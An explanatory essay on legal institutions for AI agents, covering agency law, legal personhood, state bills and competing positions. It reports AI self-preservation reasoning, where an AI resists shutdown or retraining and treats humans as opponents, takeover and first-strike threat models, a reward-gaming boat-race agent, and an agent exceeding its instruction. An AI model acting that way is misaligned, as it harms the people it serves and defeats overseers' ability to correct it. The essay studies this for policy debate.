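# Institutions needed to support coexistence between humans and AI agents

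## What a right needs before it works

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, taking actions such as buying goods or agreeing to terms. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. As of late 2026, agents shop, book travel and log in to bank accounts, and lawyers, economists and AI researchers have begun to ask which courts, registers, regulators and educational bodies people will need to live alongside them. Much of that debate concerns who should have rights, against whom, and why. But a right does little until an institution can act on it, and even an ordinary commercial dispute shows how much work that involves.

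Suppose a café owner tells an AI agent to restock the kitchen. The agent orders $9,000 of equipment, including two ovens, from a wholesaler on thirty days' credit and arranges delivery. After thirty days, the wholesaler has not been paid and wants either the money or the ovens. The café owner says the instruction covered only cups and plates. The company that built the agent points to its terms of service, which put the risk on the user.

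### Seven jobs

First, someone has to identify the actor. The wholesaler has an order form, an email address and a delivery address, and may not know that software filled in the form. Most shopping agents use the same web pages as human customers. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which counted orders across the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, found that 80% of agent orders came through those pages in the last full week of November. The other 20% went through a protocol, a channel built for agents in which the store gives the program access to its checkout.

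People and companies are easier to find than AI agents because states register them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, trace legal identity to the growth of trade and cities, when people could no longer deal only with neighbours they knew. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames to collect taxes. In Athens, only citizens could own land or enforce a contract in court, and citizenship depended on registration in the father's village unit. A firm today must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, but no equivalent registration exists for AI agents.

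Identifying the responsible party helps little if that party cannot pay, so somebody must also hold assets that a court can seize. The café has a bank account and two ovens. Hadfield and Koh point out that if the law treated the agent itself as the buyer, the agent would need assets in its own name, under its control and within a court's reach.

The court must also know who speaks for the actor. It sends papers to someone and expects a reply that admits the debt, offers a settlement or contests the claim. A company's directors reply on its behalf. An AI agent could draft a reply, but the court would need a rule on whether that reply bound the café owner, the developer or nobody.

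Then somebody has to decide the dispute. Under ordinary agency law, which governs when one party can bind another, a principal is responsible for what an agent does within its actual authority (what the principal allowed) or its apparent authority (what the principal led others to believe it had allowed). The instruction "restock the kitchen" is already vague. Hadfield and Koh expect instructions to become even more general. Their example is an agent told to go and make $1 million, and it is hard to say what falls outside that instruction.

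A judgment in the wholesaler's favour still has to be enforced. If it is against the café, an officer can seize the ovens or a bank can freeze an account. For software, the closest precedent may come from maritime law. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes the action *in rem*, a lawsuit against a thing: authorities arrest a ship, and if its owners do not appear and pay, the court sells the ship or its cargo. The law adopted this procedure because ships can do great harm while their owners are far away or hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could likewise seize an agent's operating capital or "arrest" its core software. The comparison works well for capital but less well for software, because a program, unlike a ship, may be running in several countries at once.

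All of this happens after the loss, and for $9,000 a lawsuit may cost more than it recovers. Agents therefore also need supervision in advance, through tests before release, spending limits and licences. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of a digital counterpart to occupational licensing, with special training for agents that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, and of confining some agents to approved platforms. They leave open whether public or private bodies should run such a scheme.

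Finally, the people involved need training. A judge has to understand an agent's activity log, a bank clerk has to know what to freeze, and the café owner should know what the instruction authorised. Under the licensing model, the agents need training too.

The state does not have to provide all seven. If the café had paid by card, the card network would have provided most of them, since it knows the cardholder, handles the money, rules on disputed charges and can reverse them. Hadfield and Koh note that private record-keeping and trading clubs played a large part in the commercial revolution, before any regulatory state existed. But in private arrangements, the stronger party writes the rules. Michelle (2026) reports in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* that major US banks have begun to warn customers that they could bear the cost of their agents' mistakes. Regulators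 are now reportedly examining whether such policies are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

### Rights, duties and legal persons

The wholesaler's complaint has an exact legal form. Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American legal theorist, saw that lawyers use the one word "right" for four different positions, and that each has a counterpart in somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* sets out the pairs:

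| Position of the right-holder | Counterpart in the other party | In the wholesaler's case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | The wholesaler can demand $9,000, so somebody owes it |
| Privilege (a freedom to act) | No claim to prevent the act | The wholesaler may pursue the debt or leave it |
| Power (an ability to change legal relations) | Liability (exposure to that change) | The wholesaler can forgive the debt and so end the duty |
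| Immunity | Disability (lack of power) | No outsider can cancel the debt |

The café owner also has a legal power, because agency law lets people appoint others to act for them. The judge must decide, among other things, whether switching on a program counts as using that power.

The pair that matters most for institutions is claim and duty. One party has a claim only if another has a duty, so a legislature that grants a right also imposes a duty on someone, even if it doesn't say whom. If a statute gives sellers a right to payment for whatever AI agents buy, a seller's claim is valid but worthless until some institution decides who owes the money and makes that party pay.

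Philosophers dispute whether every claim has a matching duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives an example from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, in which the law grants surviving children a share of an estate before any executor exists to owe it to them. The duty forms only when a court appoints the executor. The example has some force as an objection to Hohfeld's logic, and it also shows that the children can't collect their share until an institution acts.

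A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, such as a human being or a company. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) traces the idea from the Roman *persona ficta*, which let municipalities and religious institutions act in law, through guilds and charitable trusts to the corporation. In this account, lawmakers extended personhood because it solved problems of governance, with little regard for moral worth.

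Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of obligations, which include what the entity owes society (its responsibilities) and what society owes the entity (its rights), and they argue that lawmakers can assign these separately. They take the model from the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on property, where a villager may have the right to use a field but not to sell it. A company, for example, can own land, sign contracts, sue and be sued, but it cannot vote, marry or be imprisoned. A young child, whose personhood no one doubts, can own a house but in most legal systems cannot make a binding contract to sell it.

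So whether an AI should be a person is too coarse a question to answer. A narrower question is whether some AI entity should hold only private-law rights, meaning the rights to own property, make enforceable contracts and sue for harm. Leibo and colleagues mention the possibility of "sanctionability without suffrage". Some parts of personhood depend on others, however. A law that let the wholesaler sue the agent but barred the agent from owning anything would produce judgments nobody could collect.

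The bundle may also be empty. Baeyaert stresses that a legal system can assign liability without creating a new legal person, through strict liability (payment without proof of fault) or vicarious liability (payment for what another does, as an employer pays for an employee). Making the agent a legal person could leave the wholesaler worse off if developers blamed the agent and took less care in building it.

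### Three claims that share one word

Arguments about "AI rights" often run together three things which call for different institutions.

Humans hold some of these rights against AI agents and the people who make or use them. The wholesaler's claim to payment is one example. It doesn't depend on what the agent is like inside, and a legal system could honour it while treating every AI as equipment.

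Lawmakers might give AI entities other rights because humans would benefit. If an AI entity could hold an account in its own name, the wholesaler could collect from that account. Leibo and colleagues defend granting such rights and don't think disputes about consciousness need to be resolved first. Because usefulness is the only justification for these rights, a legislature could withdraw them if it found them harmful, and the entity would have no grounds for complaint.

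*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes rights that people find it expedient to grant AI systems from rights owed to the systems for their own sake, which are grounded in the nature of the AI. A list of the second kind might look unfamiliar, because many human rights derive from wants and needs fixed by human biology. The paper acknowledges disagreement over whether sentience alone, or moral agency alone, would be enough for personhood. If any AI system does have rights grounded in its nature, a legislature could not justly repeal them for convenience, and someone would have to argue the system's side even when no creditor or customer stood to gain.

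Leibo and colleagues would dispute this last distinction. They think all personhood is a status that communities confer, and that calling an AI a person is an emphatic political claim about which obligations should take precedence. The distinction still matters in practice because the two kinds of argument need different evidence. For example, the fact that companies can own property shows that ownership by artificial entities is workable, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI system can suffer.

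### Agents at work in late 2026

Disputes like the wholesaler's are probably still uncommon. AI agents made fewer than 1% of US purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, according to an Accenture executive quoted in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The payments company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders over the same weekend (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). Its total payments over the equivalent period of 2025 were $40 billion, two thousand times as much. But the fraud-prevention firm Accertify, which Lichtenberg also cites, found agent orders at 55% of the online retailers in its sample. Agent orders have also grown steeply from almost nothing. Forter counted 197 times as many as in the 2025 peak season, and in the final week more than half came from Muse, an agent that Meta introduced only in September.

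These figures cover consumer shopping, leave out agents that work inside businesses, and include little about access. In October CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* relayed reports that large US banks had detected unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. The agents had often got in because customers had handed over their passwords. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes retailers as split on how far to let them in. For now, banks and retailers are setting many of the terms of access themselves.

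Besides volume, the older institutions would have to cope with how easily agents can be copied, merged or replaced, and with how fast they act. An operator can run one agent as ten thousand copies. Human buyers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out across a market, but Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent may all err in the same direction. If one copy reads "restock" as "buy ovens", the others may too, and a court could face thousands of similar claims in a week. Operators can also merge two agents or replace one overnight with a retrained version. It is then unclear which agent carries the old debts and record, which is mainly a problem for registers. By Hadfield and Koh's account, about $1 trillion of value vanished in 15 minutes in the 2010 "Flash Crash", which automated trading probably made worse. No court can hold a hearing in that time, so safeguards against such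 a loss have to be in place beforehand.

There are three competing positions on how to build adequate institutions. The first would keep AI legally a tool and hold a named human or organisation responsible for whatever an agent does. The second would let AI entities own property, make contracts and go to court, so that people who deal with them can enforce agreements against them directly. The third would provide guardians and hearings for AI systems that have their own interests.

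## First position: AI stays a tool and a named human answers for it

Supporters of the first position think that the wholesaler's dispute is with people, and that the law already has ways to settle it. Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, argues that when a robot or AI agent does harm, the legal question is how to divide duties among the people who designed, sold and used it. He uses the term "homunculus fallacy" for the belief that a little person inside the program makes its choices. In the café case, a judge would have to decide how much care the owner, the developer and the wholesaler each owed the others.

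In later work, Balkin and the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres argued that current AI programs have no intentions, so courts should judge the people behind them by objective standards such as reasonable care. In their view, nobody should owe a lighter duty because they gave a job to an AI agent instead of a human employee.

The law already treats companies as persons, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that a company's responsibility still leads back to identifiable humans. Australia's Corporations Act, for example, counts as an "officer" anyone who takes part in a company's decisions or can significantly affect its finances. These people can suffer consequences when the company breaks the law, whereas an AI system cannot be jailed.

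People who agree on little else share this view. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024), Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale write out of concern about surveillance and injustice. They think the best analogy for robot rights is corporate rights, which they believe have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), Ehrett starts from the older American doctrine that rights follow from human nature as God created it. Both papers expect AI personhood to protect AI companies from lawsuits.

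### *The Rights Monster*

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case for this position. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. They oppose both natural and juristic personhood for AI, on different grounds. Natural personhood, which humans have, recognises rights that a being deserves for its own sake, while juristic personhood, which companies have, is a practical arrangement.

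Hoel and Aguirre argue against natural personhood for AI systems. Humans have it, they say, because each human is a lasting subject of experiences that can be good or bad for that person. An AI system would therefore qualify only if it had conscious experience that was unified, felt good or bad, and endured over time. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all, given their architecture. Even a conscious system might have the wrong kind of experience, they add, because frontier systems increasingly resemble swarms. An operator can run one model in thousands of conversations at once, and it is hard to say which of those conversations, if any, would be the lasting subject of a right.

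The science behind this step is unsettled, as Hoel acknowledges in a companion paper. Researchers have proposed hundreds of theories of consciousness and agree on none. Estimates that pool many theories can put the chance that an AI system is conscious anywhere from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, proposes to get round the problem by engineering: developers would build networks that no credible theory could call conscious. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.)

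Hoel's main reference point is a lookup table, a list that pairs every possible input with a stored output. Most theories of consciousness tie it to something inside a system, such as feedback loops or representations of its own states, and a lookup table has almost no internal structure. It could count as conscious only under a theory based on behaviour alone, and Hoel considers such theories untenable. Engineers could make networks more like lookup tables. They could also break up any unity in a network's processing, or design the network to fail the conditions set by leading theories. Hoel expects this to improve safety too, since a model with good reason to believe it feels nothing would have no moral claim of its own against being shut down.

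This is still a research programme. A lookup table that behaved intelligently would be astronomically large, so someone has to show that a network can be made more like one and stay useful. Success would not settle the status of models already in use, or answer Leibo and colleagues' case for giving AI agents property and contract rights where these are useful to humans.

Hoel and Aguirre's argument against those rights is about control. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) describes rights as freedom from control combined with power to act. Over several hundred years, companies have gained many person-like rights, including the right to spend money to influence elections. An AI that ran a company with no human in charge could use all of these rights.

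The main example is Delaware, which is considering an "Artificial Intelligence Company". *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a legal entity through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued, inside a supervised test programme. It was still a proposal on 19 November, when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) explained it. By then, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee had written to the governor to request documents, according to *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026).

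Hoel and Aguirre predict that limited rights of this sort would grow into full ones. People see AI systems as persons more readily than they do companies, and an AI system can argue its own case. The history of corporations partly supports this prediction. Ehrett notes that at the American founding a business corporation had only the powers its charter listed, while the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision gave corporations broad free speech rights. But companies still can't vote. The Court in *Citizens United* also reasoned that corporations are associations of citizens, so a later court could refuse the same protection to a company with no citizens in it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that governments can also dissolve the corporations they create.

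Besides qualiaphobic design, Hoel and Aguirre recommend that a natural person control every AI system, that AIs be on a register, and that humans be able to read an AI's decisions in court. These measures are meant to stop firms from using an AI to avoid liability. In the café case, the wholesaler could use the register to find the owner, and the judge could use a readable record to see how "restock the kitchen" became an order for ovens. Readable decisions may be the hardest of these to deliver because, as Ehrett observes, engineers often cannot explain why their own systems reach a particular result. They can log what the agent did, but may not be able to give a true account of why.

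### Copies, votes and liability shields

In *Should AIs be people too?*, published by Aguirre's institute in June, Brakel (2026) argues that copying makes AI unlike anything that has received personhood before. A company moves only as fast as the humans who direct it, whereas an operator can make millions of near-identical copies of an AI system overnight, all with essentially the same interests. "One person, one vote" assumes that nobody can manufacture persons. If AI systems could vote, anyone with 500,001 copies could outvote a city of 500,000 voters.

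Giving AI systems free speech rights raises a similar difficulty. They can produce speech with almost none of the time and effort it takes a human, so they could flood public debate. Brakel expects they would also sue to overturn modest safeguards, such as labels on AI-generated content, and might sometimes win.

These arguments work well against groups such as the United Foundation for AI Rights, which by Brakel's account wants political rights for AI, but less well against a proposal limited to property, contracts and lawsuits. Copying would still cause trouble under that proposal, because if every copy could own assets, an operator could spread its money across thousands of copies and leave creditors to work out which one owed the debt.

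Brakel's point about liability applies directly to private-law rights. A firm could set up an AI entity, have it take risks that the firm would not take itself, and let it fail when things went wrong. Brakel compares this to an ordinary subsidiary, which firms can already use in a similar way. But a subsidiary has human directors with legal duties, and an AI entity might have none. For this reason, Brakel repeats the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning about companies "without humans", which Argentina's government now proposes to allow. Brakel also doubts that penalties would work on the entity itself. Nobody knows whether losing money or the threat of being switched off would deter an AI system the way a fine or prison deters a person.

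Brakel writes that under present law AI systems are tools and the companies that create them are "on the hook". The developer's terms of service in the café case and the US banks' warnings to their customers show that the position is less settled than that.

### What the position needs in practice

Much of this position's appeal is that it relies mostly on existing institutions. The wholesaler would sue a café or a software company in an ordinary court and collect from an ordinary bank account. Three things would have to be in place.

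Every agent would need a responsible person, either a human being or an organisation with humans in charge of it. The responsible person should be able to set the agent's limits, stop it and pay for the harm it does. Putting a name on a form is not enough, because a manager responsible for ten thousand agents cannot review everything they do and may end up taking the blame for choices that someone else built into the software.

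Courts would also have to apply ordinary liability law to AI products, and companies have resisted this. A mother sued Character.AI in Florida after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with its chatbot. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words and that product-liability law did not apply because the chatbot was a service. The judge accepted neither argument in May 2025 (Schneier, 2026, *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*). The ruling allowed the claim to proceed without deciding whether the company was liable. Ehrett argues that the speech defence is already a covert argument for AI rights, because the company's brief said that the First Amendment protects speech, "not just human speakers".

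Finally, company registrars would have to refuse any filing that named an AI system as a director, manager or owner. Otherwise the café owner could avoid responsibility by forming a company, appointing the agent to run it and transferring ownership to the agent.

### The laws so far

The European Parliament initially considered the opposite approach, suggesting in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. *Tool or Colleague?* recounts that hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against the idea and that later EU proposals dropped it.

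Since 2022, legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills that deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-conscious or contain related provisions, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Four states have enacted theirs. These include Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Idaho and Utah laws bar government bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person, and SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that North Dakota has done the same.

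Tennessee's SB 837 excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" in state law, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The governor signed it in April 2026, according to the same site's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further than these. It would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood and declare that they have no consciousness or self-awareness. It would also stop them from acting as a spouse, manager or property owner, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*. Banning AI managers and owners would give this position the restriction it needs in company law. But the bill has not passed, and on 9 November *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that lawmakers would probably miss their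 December deadline for AI legislation.

Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill, HB 3546, by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. The bill had received a "do pass" recommendation by 20 April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The Regulatory Review did not list it as law in late June, but that list also omitted Tennessee's bill, which had been signed. Bills in South Carolina, Washington and Missouri were pending then.

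Critics object most to the clauses about consciousness. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* calls whether AI can be conscious a scientific and philosophical question that lawmakers cannot resolve, and treats the ban on personhood as a harder question with benefits and drawbacks on both sides. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* questions whether the states that ban AI personhood are being consistent, since they have also declared embryos to be people, and some defend that status by pointing to what an embryo may become. The Regulatory Review says the laws close the question permanently, which is an overstatement because a legislature can repeal a statute, although it may be slow to do so.

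The four enacted laws deny AI systems legal personhood but don't specify who answers for what those systems do. In Utah, the wholesaler could not sue the agent and would still have to find out whether to sue the café or the developer.

Voters appear to favour keeping AI under human control. In a June 2026 Voters' Voice Poll by Noble Predictive Insights for The Center Square, 77% of registered voters said AI should "always be treated as a tool controlled by humans", while 11% said advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Brakel, who reports the figures, gives neither the number of people polled nor the full question. "Legal rights or personhood" could cover anything from holding a bank account to voting, so the poll is good evidence that people want human control but weak evidence of their views on narrow commercial rights.

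### Harm that nobody could foresee

Hadfield and Koh doubt that ordinary liability law can do everything this position requires. The law rarely holds people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent, and vague instructions will lead to more such acts. For instance, the owner of the agent told to make $1 million may not know which markets it will enter or whom it will harm there. If a court applied the usual rule, the owner and the developer could both escape liability, and the victim would bear the loss. Brensing (2026) calls such cases "responsibility gaps" and favours structured cooperation between humans and AI systems over an approach that puts control first.

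Defenders of the tool position can reply that strict liability already covers acts of this kind in some fields. A person who keeps a tiger or blasts rock with explosives must pay for the harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for an employee's wrong even if no manager foresaw it. Animals are a useful comparison because they act on their own and surprise their owners, yet the law treats them as property. When campaigners asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, an appeals court refused on the ground that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Ehrett suggests that courts could rely on such cases if AI agents seemed too independent to count as mere tools.

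Strict liability would also make principals more careful about what they release. Suppose the agent saves the café owner $60 of staff time on each order, but one order in a hundred goes wrong and costs a supplier $9,000, an average loss of $90 an order. An owner who does not have to pay for unforeseen errors gains $60 an order and keeps using the agent, although it costs more than it saves. An owner who does have to pay loses $30 an order and must change something. A spending cap might cost $20 an order in delays but cut the errors to one in three hundred, reducing the average loss to $30. The owner would then gain $10 an order, and suppliers would recover what the remaining errors cost them.

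The owner in this example knows how often the agent fails, but that rate may be unknown for a new agent with an open-ended task. Strict liability would still move the loss away from the victim, but the owner could only guess how much care was worth paying for. The traditional cases also involve familiar dangers. A zookeeper may not foresee a particular escape but knows what tigers do, whereas the owner of an agent told to make money may not know what kind of harm to expect. In disputes over product design, American courts often ask whether the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk at reasonable cost, so liability can still depend on what was foreseeable.

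Agents that keep learning make it harder to choose the responsible human. According to an article from the Future of Life Institute, strict liability seems fair when a product works predictably, but a learning system's behavior depends partly on its experiences after sale, when its maker no longer controls it. A legislature could make the developer pay for faults present at release and the operator pay for faults the agent learns later. Courts would then need records detailed enough to show when a fault arose.

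## Second position: AI entities may own property, make contracts and go to court

Making humans pay for what their agents do works best while those humans can still direct and stop the agents. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that this approach will fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. To protect humans, they would give these systems private-law rights. Their argument depends on how an AI system behaves, not on whether it is conscious.

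Salib and Goldstein are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They focus on misaligned AGI, which pursues goals that people do not want. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, and a system may learn something other than what they meant to teach. Salib and Goldstein describe a well-known case in which developers rewarded an AI for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game. It learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same few targets, and never finished the race.

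They accept that a ban on building such systems might be wise until developers can make them safe, but doubt that governments could make a ban work. Their proposal is for a world in which misaligned AGI exists anyway.

### Why each side strikes first

Under present law, an AI system is property, and its owner may retrain or delete it at will. An owner whose AI shares 40% of the owner's goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. An AI capable of planning can foresee this, and it cannot achieve any goal after being shut down, so it has reason to resist. If it does, police and governments will take the owner's side, which gives the AI reason to treat humans in general as opponents.

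Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players, "AIs" and "humans", who each choose once whether to attack or ignore the other. A human attack could be shutdown, retraining or total control. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. Neither side gains much from a limited attack, because the other could recover and strike back. These are the payoffs, with the AI's first:

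| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

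The order of the payoffs matters more than their size. That order assumes that a successful attacker takes resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that attacking is better than being caught on the defensive. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. This makes it a demanding test for a legal remedy, but choosing it doesn't establish that humans and AGI will be in this position. If a first strike were worth less than 3,000 to both sides, for example because it would probably fail, they could leave each other alone without any new rights.

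Threats of fines or criminal penalties do not deter an AI in this game, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

### Why a right not to be deleted falls short

An obvious remedy is to promise the AI that nobody will delete or reprogram it needlessly. Salib and Goldstein call such protections wellbeing rights because they resemble laws against cruelty to animals. The owner could still make the AI work continuously on the owner's projects. In the revised game, humans choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between obeying and attacking. An AI that obeys while humans exploit it now gets 1,500 instead of nothing, and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 from war, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so neither has a reason to choose differently.

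This peace is fragile because the right moves value from humans to the AI, and there may not be enough to satisfy both. The AI must receive more than 1,000 or it will attack. Humans must keep more than 3,000 or they will do better by ignoring the AI, which would then attack them. The two sides therefore need more than 4,000 between them. Salib and Goldstein show that if the prize for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no wellbeing right can keep the peace.

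The promise is also hard to believe. Humans must give something up for every improvement they grant the AI, so the AI has reason to expect that they will eventually withdraw these improvements. If the AI is growing stronger, humans have a further reason to attack it while they are still more powerful.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that even people who care mainly about AI suffering should put private-law rights first. We know little about what would be good for an AI. An AI that could make contracts could choose for itself, although this would help only an AI that had something to sell.

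### How contracts change the game

An ordinary sale can be a prisoner's dilemma. In the article's example, buyer and seller get 3 each if both perform and 1 each if neither does. If only one performs, the one who cheats gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Without a court, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so no sale takes place. Under an enforceable contract, a party that cheats while the other performs must pay damages and legal costs, which leaves both with 2. Each party then does better by performing either way.

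Courts could not enforce a contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other. If one side destroyed the other, there would be no court left to hear the case and perhaps nobody to bring it. Ordinary deals are small enough to enforce, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Today the AI's owner could forbid that deal, or let it go ahead and then take the computing time.

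A successful attack wins 5,000, while a single deal earns each side only 3. But an attack ends the game, and deals can be repeated until, after 1,667 of them, each side has 5,001. Salib and Goldstein's central argument is that trade creates new wealth, so humans do not have to give up anything to make peace worthwhile for the AI.

One of the two conditions this result requires is that neither side knows which round will be the last. If they knew, each would attack in that round to get 5,000 instead of 3. Expecting this, each would attack in the round before, and so on back to the first.

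Both sides must also be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more deals. That is true only if the discounting is slight. If a player values each round's gain at a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, a player could discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer trade, but with one deal a month, the limit is below 1% a year. A risk that trade will break down has the same effect as impatience, so the argument is strongest where deals are frequent and both sides expect them to continue.

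Even with these rights, war remains possible. Trade is now a stable outcome, but so is mutual attack, because an AI that is sure humans will attack still does best by attacking. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on what each side expects. An AI that values long-run trade at 10,000 should trade unless it puts the chance of a human attack above 83%. If it values trade at only 5,100, a 10% chance of attack is enough to make attacking first the better choice.

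For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before any AI is dangerous. Humans could force a weak AI to work for nothing, so they give something up by trading with it instead. That sacrifice would give a stronger AI better evidence of human intentions than a promise would.

Salib and Goldstein also point to evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. This is reasonable evidence about people and states, but unlike AI agents, they cannot copy themselves, and few could hope to eliminate the other side for good. Heavy trade between the countries that went to war in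 1914 also failed to prevent that war, which Salib and Goldstein themselves mention as a possible case of striking a rising rival before it is too late.

### What the argument asks of institutions

A contract changes the AI's choice only if the AI expects a court to enforce it against a human. Suppose an AI delivers the vaccine design and the company refuses to provide the computing time. If judges always found for the company, the AI would face the same choice as in the game without contracts. The AI would probably give less weight to a promise of fairness than to how often AI claimants had won and whether they had collected what they were owed.

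Salib and Goldstein see a precedent in American courts, which enforce the contracts of foreign companies and non-citizens even though neither group can vote in federal elections. AI claimants would also need due process, meaning notice, a hearing and an impartial decision before they lost a protected right. A legislature would have to act before judges could develop this system case by case, because a judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract while the AI is legally property.

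The AI must also be able to keep what it earns. Salib and Goldstein use the Portuguese Inquisition to show what happens when a powerful body can seize property at will. The Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took everything they had. Foreign traders who had lent to those merchants could not recover their money, and they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants. An AI that expected its property to be seized, or taxed extremely heavily, would have little reason to trade or save.

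The AI's rights to own property and to sue for harm would have to bind its developer as well as the state. If the developer could lawfully destroy the AI, it could use that threat to dictate the terms of every deal.

A court could fine an AI that owns property, and a regulator could bar it from a line of business, as a lawyer may lose the right to practise. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how far a breach moved the AI towards power that nobody could check, because the most dangerous breaches may cause no harm at first. Brakel doubts whether a fine would deter an AI. In the model it does, because the AI needs resources for whatever goal it has. Researchers could test that assumption by observing how AI systems respond to losses.

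Deciding whom the court should fine is harder. A court needs a particular defendant, but the model treats all AIs as one player. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic if the AIs are copies with identical goals. If an AI can move its savings to a copy before judgment, the fine costs it nothing. One proposed solution is the A-corp, a company that is owned by humans, is run by AIs, and has assets a court could find.

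The model also represents humans as a single player, although one company or government could attack an AI while everyone else was trading with it. Salib and Goldstein reply that law coordinates people, since police and judges generally enforce the current law, whatever it is. That is plausible within a country, but it gives an AI less assurance about a foreign government that has granted it no rights.

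Salib and Goldstein deliberately keep the package narrow. They think rights to self-improvement, reproduction and broad privacy would probably make humans less safe, because an AI could use privacy to hide new abilities and could multiply far faster than people can. They take no firm position on political rights.

### A separate bundle for each problem

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo and colleagues arrive at similar rights, but they start from a particular governance problem and ask which rights and duties would solve it. Their comparison with ships, for example, suggests a set of rights and duties for an agent that keeps trading after its owner has disappeared. Customers could sue the agent itself and collect from its operating capital, but the agent would not need a vote or a right to object to being switched off.

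This bundle works whether or not the agent cares about losing its capital, because the customer is paid from the account either way. It therefore doesn't depend on AGI or rational strategy, and could apply to the limited agents that people use today.

Allowing people to sue an AI that cannot sue them would not solve the problem that worries Salib and Goldstein, because such an AI gains little from keeping the peace. A legislature might start with rules that protect customers and later allow the AI to bring its own claims, but only the later step would show the AI that humans were willing to be legally bound.

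### If the AI is stronger than the courts

Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems by power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, such as GPT-4, an older model that its operator could switch off at once. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. Salib and Goldstein expect rights to make a difference only for the moderate-power systems in between. If the first candidate for rights is already high-power, they write, humans are dead whether or not it receives them.

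A moderately powerful AI might still be too strong for a court officer to coerce. It could have reason to obey a judgment anyway, if the future trade it would lose by defying the court was worth more than the judgment.

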